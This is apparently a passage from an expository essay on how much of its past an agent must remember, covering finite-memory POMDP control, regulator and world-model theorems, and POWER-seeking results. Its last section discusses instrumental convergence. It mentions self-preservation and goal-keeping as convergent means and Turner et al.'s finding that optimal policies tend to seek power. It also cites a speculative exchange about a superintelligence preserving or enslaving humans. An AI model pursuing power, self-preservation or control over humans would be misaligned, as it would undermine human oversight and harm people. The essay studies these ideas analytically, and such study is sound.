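A tally covers a long stretch of the past with very little storage, so the length of a memory in steps says little about its size. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, measure memory in bits. They study finite-state controllers, which are agents with a bounded memory of at most 2ᴮ states and free use of the current observation. The cost of the limit is

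D(B) = V* − V*(B),

where V* is the best discounted return with full history and V*(B) is the best return with B bits.

Suppose the corridor ends in N doors and the cue shows which one hides a reward of 1. An agent with B bits of memory can tell apart at most 2ᴮ cues, so when 2ᴮ ≤ N it loses γᴸ(1 − 2ᴮ/N) compared with an agent that remembers everything. With two doors and no memory, the loss is γᴸ/2, which is the value of the cue in the earlier storage rule.

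Most problems don't allow such a direct count, so Kutay and colleagues prove a general lower limit. They look for a set of N situations that each call for a different action. The agent's loss is then at least

γᵗ × η × P × (H − I − 1)/log₂N,

or 0 if the last factor is negative. Here t is the time of the decision, η is the smallest loss from a wrong action, and P is the probability that the agent is in one of these situations. H is the agent's uncertainty, in bits, about which situation it is in, given what it currently sees. I is the number of those bits that its memory supplies, which is at most B.

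With 1,024 equally likely doors and 4 bits of memory, the last factor is (10 − 4 − 1)/10, so the agent must lose at least half of the available reward. The true loss is 98%. With two doors, the formula gives a lower limit of 0 even for an agent with no memory, so the limit can be far too low when there are few situations to distinguish.

In one of their examples, a sharper argument gives the exact loss. An agent tracks an object that moves at random around a ring of K positions and earns 1 for each correct guess of its position. With probability q, the agent sees the position itself. Otherwise, it sees only how far the object has just moved, which is useless unless it remembers the previous position. If the readings are always accurate and 2ᴮ divides K,

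D(B) = [γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ)] × (1 − 2ᴮ/K).

The table gives the loss for a ring of 16 positions with q = 0.2. An agent with enough memory earns 2, 10 and 100 in total at the three discount factors.

| Memory | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.75 | 6.75 | 74.3 |
| 2 bits | 0.60 | 5.40 | 59.4 |
| 3 bits | 0.40 | 3.60 | 39.6 |
| 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A more patient agent (one with a higher γ) loses more in total from a small memory, because it gives weight to more of the steps on which it guesses wrong. The loss rises much less as a share of the achievable return. With 2 bits of memory, it is 30% at γ = 0.5, 54% at 0.9 and 59% at 0.99. A more patient agent does not need more memory to avoid the loss, since 4 bits remove it in every case.

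### A count beats a window

Kutay and colleagues also construct a task in which two memories of the same size perform differently. A data packet has a hidden label, 0 or 1. At each step the agent sees the packet's age and a status reading that usually matches the label, and it earns a reward of 1 for guessing the label correctly. Occasionally a new packet arrives, with a new label and an age of 1. No packet lasts longer than 2ᴮ − 1 steps.

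An agent with B bits can store the number of 1s it has seen since the packet arrived. Together with the age, this count contains everything relevant in the readings, so the agent does as well as one with a perfect record. The same B bits could instead hold the last B readings. With B = 3, a packet's readings might be 0000001 or 1110001. The best guess is 0 for the first sequence and 1 for the second, but an agent that sees the current reading and remembers the previous three has 0001 in both cases. An agent that stores the count earns strictly more than one that stores the last B readings at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

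The difference grows quickly with size. Ten bits can hold a count that covers 1,023 readings, or a window that covers ten.

The researchers use a similar idea in RECAP, a general design in which each memory state stands for one representative belief. RECAP chooses these beliefs so that the agent can still tell apart situations that call for different actions. The table compares RECAP's average return on some standard test problems with the average returns of a window of the same size and a planner that stores its exact belief.

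| Problem | Bits | Window | RECAP | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marking | 2 | 2.56 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| shuttle | 3 | 0.00 | 32.94 | 32.94 |
| network | 3 | −108.57 | 272.62 | 290.10 |
| 4x4 | 4 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 2.08 |

RECAP had the best or joint best return of the memory-limited methods on nine of the 11 problems and the second best on the other two. Eight memory states were enough to match the exact belief on "shuttle", but 16 were too few to get most of the available return on "4x5x2".

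Any working controller also gives an upper limit on D(B), since the best possible controller can't do worse. The theorem for RECAP bounds its loss in terms of the distance between the agent's beliefs and their nearest representatives, with multipliers that grow as γ approaches 1. But it applies only if γ is small enough to stop errors from building up as the agent updates its memory, which means below about 0.01 with the settings from the experiments. A second version of the theorem replaces this requirement with a condition on the beliefs that arise. The evidence for good results with patient agents therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

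D(B) also describes the best controller of a given size, which may be hard to find. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999) ran three search methods on ten small POMDPs, 100 times each. The searches were more likely to find an optimal policy when they had more memory states than that policy needed. So an agent may benefit from spare memory while learning, even if it could later do without it.

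### How patience changes what a small memory holds

In the ring, patient and impatient agents would use 4 bits of memory in the same way. But when evidence is noisy and the memory is too small to record it all, patience also affects how an agent should use its memory.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, study an agent that must decide which of two hypotheses is true from an endless stream of signals, using only m memory states. With perfect memory, its error rate would fall to zero. With m states and equally likely hypotheses, their formula for the lowest long-run error rate simplifies to

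1/(1 + ρ^((m−1)/2)),

where ρ is the largest likelihood ratio that a signal can have, divided by the smallest. For signals that are right 75% of the time, these ratios are 3 and 1/3, so ρ is 9. The lowest error rate is 25% with two states, 10% with three, 3.6% with four and 1.2% with five.

An agent with three states, "low", "middle" and "high", can approach 10% by following a simple rule. From the middle, it moves in the direction of the next signal. In the low or high state, it ignores signals that agree with the state, and returns to the middle with some probability x when a signal disagrees. If it has to decide while in the middle, it guesses at random.

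If x = 1, the long-run error rate is 19%, because a few misleading signals are enough to make the agent abandon a correct belief. The rate falls to 11% at x = 0.1 and 10.1% at x = 0.01. But if x = 0, the agent keeps whatever belief its first signal indicated and is wrong 25% of the time. The error rate gets closer to 10% as x shrinks but never reaches it, so no rule of this form is best.

An agent that will have to decide sooner needs a larger x, because otherwise it would rarely have time to correct a bad start. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies this case. After each signal, the stream ends with a fixed probability and the agent has to choose. A lower probability corresponds to a higher discount factor, meaning a more patient agent. Wilson finds that the best use of a finite memory can produce "stickiness", a reluctance to change one's mind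 that psychologists usually treat as a bias.

For the three-state rule, one can calculate the best x for different average numbers of signals. The agent starts in the middle.

| Average number of signals | Best x | Average stay in the correct extreme state | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 5 signals | 23.7% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 11 signals | 18.3% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 30 signals | 13.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 90 signals | 11.0% |

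(The stays assume that the stream continues.) The agent has the same three memory states in every row, but its memory reflects older evidence when the decision is further off. A longer plan makes the memory change more slowly but doesn't make it larger.

This works only if the hypotheses stay fixed. In Monte and Said's changing market, a firm that held on to old evidence would be slow to notice that demand had switched.

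Randomness is essential to the rule. To ignore 99 contrary signals out of 100, a deterministic agent would have to count them, which takes extra memory states. A random draw has the same average effect without the extra states. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that the saving has no upper limit. For any m, there are problems in which every deterministic rule with m states does little better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right.

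### When a shorter plan works better

So far, the planner has known the exact odds in its world. A planner that has to estimate them from limited data may do better with a shorter horizon, even when judged by long-run reward.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for an uncertain reward, which it estimates from a few trials with a typical error of 0.4. If the later reward's true average is 0.8, a planner with a discount factor γ close to 1 overestimates it enough to wait about 31% of the time, which reduces its average reward by 0.06. A planner with γ = 0.9 almost never makes this mistake, because it waits only if its estimate exceeds 2.87. But if the true average is 1.5, the planner with γ = 0.9 still takes the 1 and loses 0.5, while the planner with γ close to 1 chooses wrongly about 11% of the time and loses 0.05 on average.

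*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) also divides a planner's loss into bias and variance. It builds on a known result that every finite MDP has a Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes. The bias is the loss from planning with a smaller discount factor γ, even with a perfect model. The variance is the additional loss from planning with an estimated model. Both are measured at the Blackwell discount factor. Above that value the bias is zero, so raising γ further has no benefit and can still increase the variance.

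The bound on the total loss depends on how much the agent's actions change the odds of the next state and how much the best achievable return differs between states. If actions have no effect on later states, a myopic planner loses nothing.

When the state is hidden, the agent plans over summaries of its history instead of states. Lefebvre and Durand prove that its actions can't affect these summaries more than they affect the underlying states. The differences in value also tend to shrink, because each summary averages over several states. This is guaranteed only if a policy based on the summaries is nearly as good as one based on the states. Their results for hidden states cover the bias but not the variance.

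They tested the idea on 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each, making them harder to observe by having several states look the same. As the number of distinct observations fell from ten to one, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall, and with a single observation γ = 0 was enough. A short horizon also caused less bias when the agent could observe less.

The agents in this experiment remember only their latest observation. An agent that can't tell its states apart has fewer useful choices to plan, so it needs less look-ahead to find the best one. The experiment therefore shows that a poor memory can reduce the benefit of a long plan. It doesn't test whether an agent with a good memory would also do better with a shorter plan.

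In a second experiment, agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers trained ten agents for each combination of five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise, and tested each on 100 runs. Without noise, the longest horizon (γ = 0.98) gave the best results. With moderate noise, some agents with shorter horizons did better than those with the longest. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task. Lefebvre and Durand attribute the result at moderate noise to lower bias, but they didn't measure bias and variance separately, and noisy sensors could also make long-range estimates less reliable.

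In both experiments, the researchers fixed what the agent could remember before they varied γ, so the results do not include any loss from facts a less patient agent would choose not to store.

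## Does competence force an agent to keep information about its past?

The storage rule predicts what a planner with a known horizon will keep. A selection theorem starts from performance instead, and shows that any agent that does well enough on a set of tasks must have a certain internal structure, however far ahead it plans. Several such theorems exist, but most are about knowledge of how the world works, not memory of what has happened in it.

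### The good regulator theorem

An influential early example is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator observes a system's state S and takes an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, minimizes the entropy H(Z), and uses no unnecessary randomness.

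Suppose a heating controller faces mild or cold weather with equal probability. In mild weather, it always brings the room to 20 °C. In cold weather, it chooses between 20 °C and 15 °C with equal probability. The room is then at 20 °C three quarters of the time, and H(Z) is 0.81 bits. If the controller always chooses 20 °C, H(Z) falls to zero.

The general proof works the same way. A regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state can lower the entropy by switching entirely to whichever of those outcomes is already more likely overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, a regulator without unnecessary randomness always picks the same one.

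So the theorem proves only that R is a function of S. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) writes that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has ever seen on a maths paper. He points out that a regulator that copies S to its output would count as a "model", however complicated the system is. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that takes the same action in every state would count too. Neither regulator needs a memory, because the first can see S when it acts and the second takes the same action whatever S is.

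Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a controller that reliably heats the room to 60 °C achieves it perfectly. A reader objects in the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) that a narrow range of outcomes can be centred on any value.

### Storing data before the game is known

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages, first by replacing low entropy with high expected utility as the regulator's goal and letting the regulator see only some data X that bears on S. The best action then depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), which is the regulator's belief state after seeing X. If two values of X give the same posterior, the same action is best for both. So a regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly acts as if it had calculated the posterior and discarded X.

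A regulator needn't calculate anything, since a lookup table from data to actions would behave identically. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a matching result for entropy, and stresses that theorems of this type describe the relation between inputs and outputs, not the regulator's internal structure.

To draw conclusions about the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M and then loses access to X. Later it receives new data Y, which determines which game it is playing, meaning how its action and the state produce a payoff. It then chooses its action R using only M and Y. A strategy lists the action it would take for each possible Y.

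1. If two values of X give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same problem after both, so the best strategy is the same.
2. Suppose the set of games is rich enough that, whenever two values of X give different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one game. Different posteriors then have different best strategies.
3. The regulator's strategy can depend on X only through M. An optimal regulator must therefore store a different M for each posterior.
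4. If M also contains as little information as possible, it doesn't distinguish between values of X that give the same posterior, because they call for the same strategy.

M therefore has exactly one value for each posterior. The regulator can use any encoding, but it must store the whole posterior and nothing else.

For example, suppose the cue at the start of the corridor is a sign that is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and the agent can tell which kind it is looking at. If the agent only ever has to choose a turn, it should turn left after either kind of left-pointing sign, so it can store both as the same memory. Now suppose the junction sometimes offers a sure reward of 0.75 as an alternative to gambling on a turn. The agent should refuse the reward after the 90% sign and accept it after the 60% sign, so it has to remember which kind it saw. If the sure reward could be any amount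 between 0 and 1, the agent would have to remember the exact probability.

### What each assumption contributes

The theorem assumes an optimal regulator, because a suboptimal one can forget anything and just perform worse. The regulator must also be optimal over a period that includes Y's arrival. A planner whose look-ahead ends before Y arrives may choose the best plan it can see and still discard X, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

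The delay matters because a regulator that could still see X when it acted wouldn't need M, just as an agent in the corridor wouldn't need to remember the cue if it stayed on the wall.

If the set of games is too small, the regulator can merge posteriors that always call for the same action. This happened with the two signs before the offer of a sure payment.

Without the limit on storage, M could be a complete recording of X, which the regulator consults once it knows the game. M would then contain enough information to calculate the posterior without containing the posterior itself. But M must still differ whenever the posterior differs, because the third step of the proof relies on optimal play across many games and doesn't use the storage limit.

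Wentworth also assumes that there is only one best strategy, mainly to simplify the proof. If two strategies tied, the regulator could use one after some values of X and the other after different values with the same posterior, and M would have to distinguish between those values for no benefit. The requirement that M store as little information as possible rules this out, so he expects the conclusion to hold without the assumption.

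Even when every assumption holds, M keeps only the information about the past that bears on S. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* goes further and argues that an agent needs to model only what affects its utility. On this view, regulator theorems don't conflict with the success of model-free learning, in which an agent learns which actions work without learning to predict the world. Wentworth replied that he fully agreed about the original theorem and at least somewhat about his own. With the rich set of games, every difference between posteriors affects utility in some game, which narrows the disagreement.

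### Knowing how the world works

Richens and colleagues replace Wentworth's games with goals for an agent to achieve in a world it can fully see. The world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's success rate on every goal of depth up to n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate.

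The proof shows how to work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and the agent has to press it ten times. Before starting, it chooses between two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. With r = 2, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62% chance of success. With r = 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches its choice between r = 2 and r = 3. An observer who sees the switch can infer that three openings in ten is typical and estimate the probability at about 0.3.

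For a transition with true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this limit for P = 0.5.

| Depth n | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | Half the best success rate (δ = 0.5) | A tenth of the best success rate (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

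An estimate of 0.5 cannot be wrong by more than 0.5, so an error limit above 0.5 is of no use to the observer. At depth 2, even a perfect agent might know very little about this transition. But an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate at depth 500 must know about as much as a perfect agent at depth 50. However, a perfect agent at depth 50 may not have learned that a rare event can happen, because for P = 0.01 the error limit is 0.02, twice the probability.

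Richens and colleagues prove a separate result for myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every one of these goals, its policy isn't enough to bound any transition probability. To reach a state in one step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether two actions have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.2.

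The researchers also tested the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour and measured the greatest depth, n, at which each agent's average shortfall from the best success rate stayed within 4%. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as this depth increased. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about δ, so the method can work even where the guarantee doesn't apply, though this test used only a very small world.

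In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment when the agent pursues only one reward. In a world with N states and m actions, where every set of transition probabilities is equally likely in advance, the best policy carries exactly N log₂ m bits of information about those probabilities. With 20 states and five actions, the policy carries about 46 bits, while the world has 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

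The reason is easiest to see for a myopic agent, which maximises only its next reward. Before anyone knows the probabilities, each of the m actions in a state is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best provides log₂ m bits. For longer horizons, Harwood and colleagues use a similar symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one policy is best into an equally likely world where another is best. The total number of bits is the same for a finite horizon, discounted reward and long-run average reward, so a more far-sighted agent's policy doesn't reveal more. This is consistent with the result for myopic agents, because a ranking of actions is information about the world even if it doesn't limit any single probability.

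### A world model without memories

A model of how the world changes doesn't have to include a record of particular past states. An agent can know that a button opens a door 30% of the time without remembering whether the door opened on the last press. It may have learned that figure from thousands of presses, but the figure doesn't show the result of any one of them.

Harwood and colleagues study agents whose policies choose each action from the current state alone, so an agent in the 20-state world can hold 46 bits of information about how its world works and none about its own past. The agent would gain nothing from remembering its past, as in any fully observed MDP with a reward for each state.

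The agents that Richens and colleagues study may need some memory, because their goals can depend on the past. An agent with 50 sub-goals to complete in order generally has to know how many it has finished, which takes less than 6 bits. But the theorem doesn't depend on this memory, because the choice that reveals the agent's knowledge comes at the start, before the agent has any progress to remember.

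Adding hidden states doesn't necessarily change this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and to worlds that the agent sees only partly. The error limit is somewhat larger, and the agent's δ has to be below ½ because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two goals always achieves at least half the best success rate, so at δ = ½ its choices might reveal nothing. With P = 0.5 and 50 attempts at the transition, the error is at most 0.11 for a perfect agent and at most 0.18 for one with δ = 0.4.

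The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the policy in the proof never uses observations. The agent uses its first action to choose between the goals and then moves at random. With no deadline, it eventually makes all the required attempts. It only has to remember that it has already made its first move.

Cifuentes notes that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't have to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

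### When forgetting must lower the score

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem about memory in partially observable worlds. The theorem compares pairs of histories that end with the same observation. Since the agent's current observation is the same in both cases, any difference in its behaviour must come from its memory.

A test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible event in the observations that follow, for example "walk to the junction, turn left and find a reward". The agent bets on whether the event will happen, and then the actions take place. Its regret is the share of the best possible success rate that it loses. If an event has a 75% chance, betting on it wins 75% of the time and betting against it wins 25% of the time, so betting against it has a regret of 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds.

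Suppose the event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another, and the agent's memory is the same in both cases. It has to bet the same way after both. If it always bets on the event, its regret is zero after the first history and two thirds after the second. If it tosses a coin, its regret is one third after each. Any other way of randomizing the bet also gives an average regret of one third across the two histories, so no policy based on this memory can avoid the loss.

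In general, let γ be the margin by which the two probabilities differ from even odds, so that one is at least ½ + γ and the other at most ½ − γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) A wrong bet then has a regret of at least

c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

Suppose an evaluator draws a pair of histories and a test at random. Let q be the probability that the agent's memory has merged the two histories and that the test calls for opposite bets with margin γ. Nayebi's theorem is

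average regret ≥ q × c(γ) / 2.

With γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, c(γ) is 2/3 and the average regret is at least 0.1. Conversely, an evaluator who measures an average regret of 0.02 can conclude that the agent wrongly merged histories in at most 6% of the draws at this margin.

In the corridor, the test about turning left has probability 1 after one cue and 0 after the other. The margin approaches its maximum of ½, and c(γ) approaches 1. If every pair has one walk from each cue, an agent that has forgotten the cue has regret of at least ½, which is exactly what it loses by guessing.

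For this task, an agent's competence also determines the minimum number of bits it must hold about the cue. An agent that bets correctly 90% of the time must hold at least 0.53 bits when it bets, the same amount as a stored copy of the cue that is wrong 10% of the time.

Nayebi's theorem doesn't require a perfect agent, since it applies to average performance and to agents that act at random. But it defines competence as skill at predicting the results of prescribed actions. Nayebi argues that adding a bet loses no generality, since any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting. This shows that the bet doesn't disturb the world, but not that ordinary work contains enough such choices. A robot that does one job well might lose most bets about rooms it never enters.

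### Which pasts an agent may merge

Nayebi emphasises that what an agent must remember depends on the tests. If no test requires different bets after two histories, the theorem does not require the agent to remember which one occurred. For example, suppose an agent entered a room by either the north door or the south door, and nothing it could do later would reveal which. Even if it has zero regret on every possible test, it may have forgotten which door it used.

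The theorem gives only a weak reason to remember when few tests require the agent to tell the two histories apart. If only one draw in a hundred calls for opposite bets, then at a margin of 0.25 the theorem guarantees a regret of just 0.003 for an agent that always merges them. The sequence-prediction task had the same weakness, since an excellent predictor could forget a letter that seldom returned.

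Simple bets also miss differences in confidence. One of the two left-pointing signs meant a 90% chance that the reward was on the left, and the other meant a 60% chance. Both chances are above one half, so the agent should make the same bet after either sign and loses nothing by treating them as the same. Nayebi proves that simple bets can't generally reveal an agent's exact probabilities, even when the agent is optimal.

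He then adds bets that work like the sure payment at the junction. The agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance λ of winning. If an evaluator offers K evenly spaced values of λ, the agent's choices reveal its probabilities with an average squared error of at most

2 × average regret + 1/(4K²).

With ten values of λ, an agent that has merged the two signs must have an average regret of at least 1%. Its choices imply the same probability after both signs, and the best compromise, 0.75, is off by 0.15 after each. The squared error is therefore at least 0.0225, of which 1/(4K²) accounts for only 0.0025. Offering many lotteries, like Wentworth's rich set of games, makes more differences between pasts affect the agent's choices.

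Nayebi also obtains a counterpart to Wentworth's result on minimal storage. Suppose two agents both approach zero regret on the same tests, neither keeps any distinction that the tests don't require, and the tests cover every difference that matters. Their memories must then divide the possible histories into the same groups, although the labels may differ.

*Regret Is Weighted Forgetting* (Bennett, 2026) replaces the lower limit with an exact figure. For a given memory, the smallest possible average regret equals the total weight of the histories that must be deleted so that the same bet is best for all remaining histories in each memory state. Histories with larger margins have more weight.

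For example, suppose a memory state merges three equally likely histories, and the evaluator gives a single test. The agent should bet on the event after the first two histories, with margins of 0.4 and 0.1, and against it after the third, with a margin of 0.25. By Nayebi's formula, wrong bets in these three cases have regrets of 0.89, 0.33 and 0.67. The agent does best by always betting on the event, which is wrong only after the third history and gives an average regret of 0.22. If its actual regret were 0.30, the other 0.08 would come from poor use of its memory. Forgetting can therefore explain only part of an agent's mistakes, and a bad score alone doesn't show that it has forgotten anything.

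### What if the tests cover only short futures?

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent in a ten-step corridor, using tests that cover only the next five steps. Just after the cue, those five steps show the same wall whichever cue the agent saw, so no test at that point can distinguish the two histories. If the evaluator tests the agent only at the start, the agent can forget the cue and still have zero regret.

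The position of the tests along the walk can matter more than their length. Suppose the evaluator always tests whether the agent would find a reward on the left within five steps, and does so equally often at every distance from one to ten steps before the junction. In half of these positions, the reward is close enough to reach in five steps. An agent that has forgotten the cue has a regret of ½ there and zero elsewhere, or ¼ on average. An agent with a lower average regret must still have some information about the cue when it is near the junction. Since the walls provide none, it must have carried that information from the start.

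Short tests can therefore force a long memory if they take place throughout the run, for the same reason that one-step predictions can when they are scored over a whole stream. The agent could also pass the tests by scratching an arrow on the floor five steps before the junction. Once it saw the arrow, it would no longer need to remember the cue, and the two histories would no longer end with the same observation.

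When the state is hidden, even one-step goals can force an agent to keep information about its past, because a one-step test can call for opposite bets after two histories. At the junction, the result of turning left is one step away and depends entirely on the cue, so the agent must have kept the cue to pass the test. In a fully visible world, by contrast, Richens and colleagues show that one-step goals don't force a myopic agent to know the size of any transition probability.

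These theorems don't guarantee that a short-sighted planner will keep the information it needs. A five-step planner that manages its own memory would still drop a cue if storing it carried a penalty. Nayebi's theorem implies only that such a planner can't have low regret on the tests near the junction.

### Agents that seem to need no model

Artificial life research, which studies lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, offers many apparent counterexamples to the good regulator theorem. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) cites work on simple vehicles and simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. Its own theorem covers these agents too, but gives "model" a much weaker meaning.

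In their setting, an agent and its environment change together by fixed rules, and an observer decides which combinations of their states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set R of good combinations that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then treat each internal state x of the agent as a belief about the environment's state y:

belief(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

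When the agent's internal state changes, this belief changes consistently with what the agent has just done and sensed. Virgo and colleagues conclude that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. The interpretation depends partly on the observer, who chooses the goal and the set R, and the same agent may have several interpretations.

The rule for updating beliefs lets the agent forget. After an observation, its new belief must include every state that is still possible, but it may also include states that the evidence has ruled out. Virgo and colleagues give the extreme example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. Its "belief" is always that the environment is somewhere in R. Since this is always true, the doorstop counts as a good regulator with a trivial model. With only one state, it retains 0 bits about anything. At the other extreme, a detective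 who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on what has happened so far.

Nayebi's theorem is consistent with the doorstop, because no history would make a different action better. It is also consistent with a basic thermostat, which a commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes as regulating a room without modelling or learning anything. The current temperature is enough to determine what the thermostat should do, so two pasts with the same current reading never require different actions.

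A slightly better thermostat does keep a record. To avoid constant switching, it might turn the heating on at 19 °C, turn it off at 22 °C and otherwise leave it as it is. When the room is at 20 °C, whether the heating is on shows which limit the room reached last.

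## Do agents with many possible goals tend to preserve records of the past?

The selection theorems start from tasks that an agent does well. Another approach looks for things that would be useful to an agent whatever its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means, because those means serve a wide range of final goals. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) gives his list as self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Records of the past aren't on the list, but a simple argument supports adding them.

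### The argument from lost options

An agent that burns a letter can't recover it. An agent that still has the letter can reach every future open to an agent without one, by burning the letter first, and it can also reach futures that require the letter. So if keeping the letter takes no effort or resources, an agent that doesn't yet know what its goal will be has a reason to keep it.

This applies ordinary reasoning about the value of options to records. The theorems discussed below are about options in general and don't mention records. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a self-described speculative essay, comes closer to discussing them. It argues that a superintelligent system would preserve human civilisation as a source of patterns to learn from, because a simulation can only reveal the consequences of what the system already knows. A commenter objects that flourishing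 humans are unlikely to be the best source of new patterns, and that the system might do better by enslaving humans or engineering other organisms. The reply is that interference would contaminate the data. That gives the system a reason to leave evidence unaltered only if it values unaltered evidence more than what it could produce by interfering.

*Instrumental convergence without agency* argues that any system that copies itself needs a stable record made of clearly distinguishable symbols, as in DNA. But this record describes how to build the system and needn't describe any past event.

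The argument also assumes that the agent can erase a record later but can't restore one it has erased, which isn't true of all records. An agent with a backup can restore what it erased. Once other people have copied a document, the agent can no longer erase it, so letting the document exist was the irreversible step.

### Measuring options with POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the general reasoning about options precise. They define the POWER of a state s as

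POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[ V(s) − R(s) ].

R is a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and V(s) is the best discounted return the agent can get from s under R. The expectation is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

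Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of the two rewards.

The first theorem compares two states, A and B. Suppose the futures available from A include a copy of those available from B, meaning that swapping the labels of certain pairs of states turns B's futures into some of A's. Then A has at least as much POWER as B for "most" reward functions, at every γ from 0 to 1. "Most" means that, for any reward function, among all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states, A has more POWER than B in at least as many cases as B has more than A.

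A related theorem shows that, under similar conditions, actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give the example of a vase in a room. Optimal agents tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce their options. The intact vase is like the letter, since the agent can always break it later.

Few environments contain exact copies of whole futures, so Turner and colleagues also prove results for γ = 1 that depend only on where the agent can end up in the long run. If the set of long-run outcomes reachable from one state contains a copy of the set reachable from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. POWER changes continuously with γ, so a state with strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also has more when γ is close enough to 1. Agents that maximise average reward also tend to end up in the larger set of outcomes.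 Turner and colleagues leave the link between this tendency and what agents do when γ is slightly below 1 to future work.

High POWER doesn't always make a state worth visiting. In one counterexample, an agent can take a route to a state from which it can reach any of three end points, or a more direct route to a state from which it can reach only two of them. The first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet the second route is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best end point is usually one of its two. Similarly, keeping a record might not be worthwhile if it required a detour.

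### A ticket and a gate

A ticket is a record that someone paid, and a small example shows how the POWER it gives an agent depends on the horizon. An agent is three steps from a stadium gate, and on the way it passes through two places where it has no choice to make. If it has a ticket, it can stay either inside or outside forever. Without one, it has to stay outside, and it can't get another ticket. Every place has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1.

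Without the ticket, the agent expects ½ at every step, so its POWER is ½. With the ticket, it expects ½ at the first two steps and 2/3 from then on. The rewards from the third step onward have a total weight of γ², so

POWER with the ticket = ½(1 − γ²) + (2/3)γ² = ½ + γ²/6.

The ticket's advantage is therefore γ²/6, or γᵏ⁻¹/6 if the gate is k steps away.

| Discount factor | Gate 3 steps away | 10 steps | 100 steps |
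|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.163 | 0.152 | 0.062 |
| 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.065 | 0.000005 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.0003 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

The first theorem applies here because the futures with the ticket include a copy of the futures without it. Keeping the ticket therefore has the advantage at every γ, but that advantage shrinks quickly as γ falls.

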